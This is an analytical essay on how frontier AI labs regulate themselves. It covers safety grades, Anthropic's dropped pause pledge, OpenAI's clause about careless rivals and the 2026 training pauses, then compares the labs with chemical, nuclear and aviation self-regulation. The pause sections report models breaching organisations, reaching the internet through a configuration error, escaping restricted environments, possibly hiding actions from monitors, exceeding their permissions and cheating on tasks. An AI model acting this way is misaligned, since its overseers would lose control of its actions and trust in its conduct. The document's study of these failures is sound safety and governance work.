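| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

A score of 4.0 would be an A. "Existential safety" covers how well a company is preparing for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival.

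The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training for six months, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Low grades for the labs help that campaign. One of the seven reviewers also runs a group that advocates regulation. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether one or two harsh reviewers pulled the averages down. The ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades, because a harsh reviewer is likely to be harsh on every lab.

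The Index's findings about changed policies are more reliable than either, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some now made pausing depend on what competitors did. It also found that all four had gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

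### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-documented of these changes is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

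Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. The two sets of measures differ greatly for the most powerful models. Anthropic recommends that any developer of an AI that could automate the work of a top research team make a strong argument that even the best-equipped states couldn't misuse or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage is to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its safeguards harder, and publish the results.

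Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. Suppose it is about to finish a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. But if one competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic has not promised to wait. That is probably the most dangerous case for everyone else, and it may be the most likely. OpenAI was selling a model with comparable hacking ability 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

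If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must both approve. Anthropic must also explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, a new kind of document it promises to publish every three to six months.

#### Anthropic's reasons

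Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on all the labs together. If the careful lab stops and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that announced the change:

- Its danger thresholds had turned out to be hard to read. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before they finished.
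- It had hoped that governments would act once models became visibly dangerous, but federal policy in the United States had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- It might not be able to meet the highest security requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that, because a pledge it could never break would have misled people more than an open withdrawal.

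*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but says the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

Anthropic's case is weakest where it describes how well its old policy worked. The company says the need to comply pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. At that time, it treated compliance as a condition for launching models. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public targets for security and other safeguards, is supposed to create the same pressure. But Anthropic says the roadmap's goals "are not hard commitments", so staff who want to postpone a launch will have weaker grounds for doing so.

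#### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise, and that some now consider all such commitments by labs worthless. Much of the anger comes from how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change conceded that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account.

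By the definitions above, this was a rewrite. Anthropic says it hadn't yet faced the situation it was worried about, pausing while careless rivals went ahead. It changed the policy openly, publishing the new text with its reasons. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats one executive's explanation from TIME, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when a rival was level or ahead, which was also when outsiders most needed it to hold.

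The change also fits badly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. Signatories promised, in the extreme case, not to build or release a model whose risks they couldn't control, with no exception for when competitors were careless.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. A policy needs updates to stay useful, but frequent revision means that anyone relying on a commitment has to check whether the current version still includes it.

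### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has included an exception for competition. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

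There is a reasonable case for relaxing a safeguard when another company releases a comparable model without one. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks and has no filters. A strict filter on an equally capable OpenAI model would then do little to stop attackers, who can use the free one, but it would still inconvenience people who defend networks, so relaxing it might even help.

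If every lab adopts the same clause, the least careful lab lowers the standard, the next settles slightly above it, and a third can cite them both. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition. Outsiders would at least know if OpenAI used the clause, because it has to announce it.

OpenAI's exception, as written, is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can lower a safeguard only after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's promise to delay lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The protection this wording offers also depends on who can enforce it inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on these decisions. A watchdog group has also accused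 OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework, in a case under California's SB 53. OpenAI disputes the accusation.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that tested models for catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied this, saying that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to the head of safety. The rewrite could well make the framework stricter, since OpenAI wants it to cover training as well as release. The events of that summer had shown that covering training was necessary.

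### What the labs stopped in 2026

The Index's evidence ended on 3 June, so it does not cover the most expensive restraint that labs have shown so far. Most of that restraint involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards as it tries tasks, some of which involve running code or using the internet.

| What the lab stopped | Before or after harm | Who could verify it | How it ended |
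|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work without stricter controls, 7 August | Before any known harm by Astra, but after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Work resumed task by task as controls improved |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced 18 August | After the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | After two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, disclosed 31 August | After its models had breached three organisations | Anthropic | The training pause lasted several weeks; it is unclear when the evaluations restarted |
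| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, about 20 September | After a model had got limited internet access | OpenAI, with some outside review of its systems | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Before release | OpenAI | A successor was out by November |

#### The August pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that lacked stricter controls. This is the best example of a lab acting on a safety framework before the model concerned had done any harm. The pause came more than three weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level in cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*.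 Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the attack surely made OpenAI more cautious.

The pause in reinforcement learning was a direct response to that attack. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide what could restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

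Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other use in which its models had tools. Under the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company moved resources towards safety. This is too much spending to be only for publicity, but OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to improve its monitoring, because it had learned that its own agents could attack another company.

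OpenAI says its August pause fulfilled a commitment to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI did keep that commitment, but it could have done so in almost any circumstances, because it decides which risks are unacceptable. It also decided when it had enough evidence to restart the largest run, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold.

John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that the same people had been warning everyone else for more than a year that safeguards were needed, without adopting them themselves. He wanted proper outside oversight. His criticism is fair about the timing but harsh on the August decision, which was a good one.

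In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped running cyber evaluations with outside parties and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These steps also came after harm, since its models had already breached three organisations. Outsiders had only Anthropic's own account of how much work it had stopped.

#### The September pause has ended

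OpenAI paused training again about three weeks after restarting its largest run. The Associated Press, in a report KQED published as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, noted that this was the second pause in three months and linked it to agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI said it paused because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

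OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it restarted, so the pause improved security. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could have done so with more effort.

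In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that their developers can't fully trust, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

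OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October. For those three weeks, outsiders had no good way to find out that the company was no longer holding back, including any rival deciding whether to slow down as well. This matters for Anthropic's new policy, because its promises to delay depend on good evidence about what other labs are doing.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. An agent with this fault might delete files in one folder when it only had permission to tidy another.

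OpenAI showed restraint before release by giving up a finished or nearly finished product when Anthropic and Google had just announced new models or were about to. The decision also served OpenAI's business interests to some extent, because companies don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for what its agents had done. OpenAI didn't publish the test results that would show how bad the fault was or whether it had applied a fixed standard.

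The delay was also shorter than "shelved" suggests. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned. Some outside evidence suggests that the successor behaves better than its competitors. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task instead of doing it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But cheating on a task is different from exceeding one's permission, so this doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1.

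Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI acted on the pledge within about three months. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the result as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". How much those evaluators can see will determine whether anyone outside OpenAI can verify its next pause.

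## When does an industry regulate itself well?

Frontier AI labs have made public safety promises for only about three years, which isn't long enough to show how they behave under the worst pressure. Chemical companies and the owners of nuclear power stations have regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have studied the results. Some of these schemes worked much better than others, largely because some companies had more to lose by ignoring the rules.

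### Why leave it to the labs?

A lab knows its model better than outsiders do because it has the training data, the test results and the record of what customers ask for. It can also respond to a problem faster than most legislatures could pass a law. Anthropic, for example, blocked the Amazon researchers' bypass in under three weeks. A lab can also drop a bad rule more easily. If OpenAI's ineffective limit on the length of GPT-3's output had been a law, every company would have had to obey it until the legislature repealed it.

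Self-interest gives a lab good reason to prevent harm to its own customers. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer notices and may switch to a rival. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure complements the law best for small risks and for accidents that hurt the buyer. It does much less to prevent rare disasters whose victims never bought the product. For example, a hospital that loses its computers in an attack planned with an AI model can't punish the lab by taking its business elsewhere if it was never a customer.

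### Why not?

A lab collects the revenue from a release, while third parties may bear much of the harm. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes that if frontier AI systems do a lot of damage to third parties, their developers have the wrong incentives and need close oversight.

The law could correct this by making the lab pay for the damage, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. The lab can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A richer lab has more to lose, but no company could pay for the damage a pandemic would do.

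Safety research has a similar problem, because a lab bears the whole cost of a breakthrough that its rivals can often copy. Trout therefore expects labs to do too little exploratory research. He recommends compulsory insurance for labs and works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in finding that the market fails. But economists use the same argument to justify public funding of science.

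A lab that tests for two more months may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, even if both would prefer that every lab took the time.

### Two labs and a release date

Suppose labs A and B have each built a model. Each lab can release its model early or finish testing it first. The numbers in the table are made up and represent what each choice is worth to the lab, mostly in profit.

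| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6 each | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | 5 each |

If lab B waits, lab A gets 10 by releasing early and 6 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 5 by also releasing early and 0 by waiting. So A does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait would not alone change the payoffs, since a lab that broke it while the other kept it would still get 10.

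Now suppose somebody can penalise early release. A lab gains 4 by releasing early if its rival waits (10 instead of 6), and 5 if its rival also releases early (5 instead of 0). An expected penalty above 5 therefore makes waiting the best choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty of 5.5, for example, releasing early is worth 4.5 if the rival waits, compared with 6 for waiting, and -0.5 if the rival releases early, compared with 0 for waiting.

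A penalty between 4 and 5 works only if each lab trusts the other to wait. At 4.5, a lab that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because it gets 6 by waiting and 5.5 by going early. If it expects its rival to go early, it will go early too, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. In this range, being able to check what the other lab was doing would help a great deal.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the authority catches only 25% of early releases, the penalty must exceed 20 for the expected penalty to exceed 5. That is twice the most a lab can earn by releasing early, so confiscating its profits would not be enough. Better detection matters most when the offender can't pay a large fine. If a lab has only 10 to lose, for example, no fine will work unless the authority catches more than half of early releases.

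The penalty may not need to fall on many companies. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the chemical industry, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily as long as someone can force the free-riding minority to comply too.

#### What the example leaves out

Real labs release one model after another, so they can retaliate. Suppose B responds to a broken agreement by never waiting again. A gains 4 once, then loses 1 on every later release, because it gets 5 instead of 6. A is worse off overall only after five more releases. Retaliation therefore deters a lab that expects a long series of similar contests, but not one that thinks the next model will determine who leads the industry. B also has to find out that A broke the agreement, and OpenAI kept quiet for three weeks about restarting its training.

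A lab also shares part of its reputation with its rivals, because the public may blame all AI companies for one company's disaster. This gives each lab a reason to care how the others behave, but it also lets a careless lab free-ride on the good name of the careful ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, not just the firm at fault.

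Liability can deter early release as the penalty does. If releasing early brings a 10% chance of an accident for which the lab would have to pay 60, its expected cost is 6 and it waits. If the lab has only 30 to pay with, its expected cost falls to 3 and it releases early.

Rules work less well when they don't cover every competitor. If the authority can punish A but not B, B releases early and gets 10, while A waits and gets 0. The rule protects the public from A's careless release but not B's, and A has good reason to lobby against it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

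The example also assumes that labs know how dangerous their models are. Trout describes what happens when well-meaning companies can make mistakes, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If the labs judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is about 10% with two labs and 40% with ten. Penalties do little to prevent this, because each lab thinks it is doing the right thing. Sharing test results before a release might help more.

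Finally, the table shows only the labs' payoffs. Labs might agree to wait because waiting benefits them at their customers' expense, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. It can also prevent useful agreements, because it often limits how far companies may punish each other for breaking a collective rule.

Andrew King, a business professor who has studied voluntary schemes in several industries, identifies three features of the more effective ones in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). They discipline members through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. They have a forum for changing the rules.

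*Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar view of AI. It rates self-regulation without independent certification the weakest of four ways to govern models while they are in use, mainly because some safeguards mean little unless a trusted outsider vouches for them. The low rating follows partly from how the paper defines self-regulation. The paper acknowledges that an industry could set up accredited laboratories and independent auditors, which could raise the rating.

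### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In the 1980s several accidents damaged the reputation of chemical companies, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Over that decade, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People generally didn't distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Jennifer Nash, who has compared trade-association codes in the United States, finds that they arise in industries like this one, which the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

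In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but by any amount, so a programme to save office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

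In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that US law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that estimate.

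When Responsible Care began, its members polluted more than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by almost half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

King and Lenox explain this as opportunism. Companies with poor records join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Once they are members, the public can't easily tell them from the good ones, so they feel less pressure to improve. The association also wanted to repair the industry's reputation, and it could do that more cheaply by changing public opinion than by cutting emissions.

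The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that the programme didn't help. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger returned to the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with data up to 2001. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could attribute pollution to the programme that it hadn't caused. They dealt with this partly by using data on which firms had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution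 by 4% a year.

The programme did better on accidents. The same two economists estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found an effect, but its size is very uncertain. The programme probably did better here because the codes helped companies do what was already in their interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly drifts over other people.

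#### Did outside checks fix it?

The industry accepted some of the criticism. When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required outside certification for Responsible Care itself.

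Two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 found no clear benefit from third-party certification, although King and Lenox's account implies that it should have helped. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared 821 plants and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may still have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. But if the rules require only that a company have a waste-reduction programme, an auditor can truthfully certify that it has one even if its emissions stay the same.

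By 2024, nearly 1,200 facilities were undergoing outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The association reports that its members had cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2%, though 14% more facilities were reporting them.

Like the early members of Responsible Care, AI labs share a reputation they want to protect, write their own targets, and mostly report their own progress. A lab's safety framework can also require testing for misuse without limiting how many attacks may succeed, much like requiring less waste without specifying how much less.

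Frontier labs can watch each other more easily than chemical companies can, because there are far fewer of them. But outsiders know much less about the labs. King and Lenox could show that the programme failed only because the law made every factory report its emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public register records how often people misuse each lab's models, or how often the labs' own agents break out of a test.

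### INPO and nuclear power

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for his account of INPO, *Hostages of each other*, and describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. His title refers to the industry's discovery that another accident at any plant could turn the public against every company.

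Shared financial risk alone did not lead nuclear operators to regulate themselves. Since 1975, according to Trout, federal law has required every operator to contribute if an accident at another operator's plant costs more than the owner's insurance covers. Operators therefore had a financial interest in one another's safety four years before Three Mile Island, but they created INPO only after that accident.

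US nuclear plant operators pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants, studies what goes wrong and spreads good practice. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the US nuclear navy, which had an outstanding safety record. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to the way it deals separately with workers, managers and top executives.

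INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but insurance gives it more leverage. The operators' jointly owned insurer won't cover a company that isn't a member, and it uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, backs up both forms of pressure because it can take away an operator's licence. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how INPO used a leak to the NRC to get two top executives of a delinquent company fired.

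In the two-lab example, INPO raises the chance of detection, and the NRC and the insurer supply the penalty. Responsible Care had little of either. The NRC also benefits because INPO looks more closely than the NRC does. The NRC's chair describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

INPO's effect on reactor safety is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure to cut pollution. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so either it or INPO could have improved safety. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026),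 INPO's own head of strategy says the utilities' staff deserve most of the credit.

INPO may have lasted partly because safety and profit coincide more than its members expected. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A plant that runs safely also tends to run more of the time, so a utility may follow INPO's advice even when nobody is checking.

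#### Can other industries copy it?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US presidential commission considered recommending a body modeled on INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chair said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). James Ellis (2015) is more pessimistic, since the subtitle of his *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* is about why the arrangement can't be replicated.

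INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers to the nuclear industry. Of the nine start-ups in a government pilot programme for new reactors in April 2026, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Most had never built a reactor, and one said it was too early to commit. At the same time, the NRC planned to cut inspections at power plants, and its chair justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections may be reasonable for experienced utilities, but if INPO's members behave well partly because they fear the NRC, weakening the NRC could make INPO less effective too.

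There are few AI labs, just as there were few reactor operators, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies nuclear power and aviation and concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important role in AI too. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as an early version of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

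The biggest difference between the nuclear utilities and the AI labs is competition. King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited economic competition between the utilities. A utility in Georgia loses few customers by telling one in Illinois how it avoids a pump failure. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and a lab that shares what it learns about controlling a model may reveal how it built the model. A utility also needs the NRC's licence to operate, whereas a US lab needs no comparable licence to train a frontier model. Trout proposes to fill part of this gap by requiring the leading labs to insure themselves against catastrophes through a mutual company, which could then inspect them as INPO inspects reactors. This might work without a disaster to prompt it, but the government would have to force the labs to join.

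### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. This is closer to co-regulation than to pure self-regulation. It makes sense in principle because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA has too few engineers of its own.

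For the 737 MAX, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. The FAA missed the system's flaws while certifying the plane in 2015 and 2016 (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed less than five months apart. All 346 people on board died, according to NBC San Diego, and authorities around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months.

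The US Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification in February 2021, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Perhaps its most worrying finding was that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS at the FAA, as AVweb summarised it. The FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in an existing type of aircraft, the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments, and the two organisations communicated badly.

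The employees who approved designs for the FAA also worked for Boeing, and the auditors discussed concerns that these employees faced undue pressure. The auditors doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem in the Boeing unit that did this delegated work, even after reforms. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This happened while the FAA was deciding whether to let the plane fly again, when the stakes were widely known.

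The FAA had the legal power that the chemical association lacked. It could have refused to certify the plane, but this power was of little use because the FAA didn't understand what it was approving. Boeing also had a very strong reason to avoid a crash, and its new plane was grounded for 20 months when it failed to do so. A large penalty doesn't prevent an accident if the company underestimates the risk, or if managers under pressure to finish a product don't pass on what their engineers know.

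AI regulators could easily end up in the FAA's position. A lab runs most of the tests on its own model, understands those tests best, and can pay more for the experts a regulator needs. It may also present a new model as a modest update of one officials have already examined, even though the update adds an important new ability. If officials read only the lab's summary, they may approve something they don't understand.

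Aviation is still the easier case in some ways. The FAA can draw on decades of engineering experience, while nobody has agreed how much testing makes a frontier model safe. A crash is also obvious, and investigators can usually find out what caused it, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped to plan it. And authorities could ground every 737 MAX, much as the US government did with Fable 5, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

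## What evidence would justify wider release?

The FAA approved the 737 MAX without understanding its new software. Some safety-critical industries guard against this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company has to set out its reasons in full so that a sceptical reader can look for the weakest one. AISI began adapting safety cases to AI in 2024 and applies the term to training as well as release.

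### Claim, argument, evidence and threshold

Suppose a lab has let 10,000 approved customers use a model and now wants to open it to 10 million people. Its safety case would start with a claim, for example that over the next six months the model won't enable anyone without specialist training to carry out a serious cyberattack they couldn't have managed otherwise. Evidence can count against this claim because it specifies an attacker, a harm, a period and a comparison, all of which are missing from "the model is safe."

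The argument in a safety case connects its claim to things the lab can test. The lab might argue that the model can't plan such an attack, that it can but the safeguards keep the plan from users, or that staff would notice an attack early enough to stop it. Each argument needs its own evidence. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A safety case that covered only customers would have left out the attack on Hugging Face.

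The lab also needs to set a threshold, the result that would make it hold the model back, and write it down before seeing any results. Suppose the safeguards are inadequate, but each test has a 20% chance of passing them anyway. A lab that runs five independent tests and decides afterwards which one matters has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to rely on (1 − 0.8⁵). This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have spent a year on a model can easily persuade themselves that the test it passed was the best-designed one.

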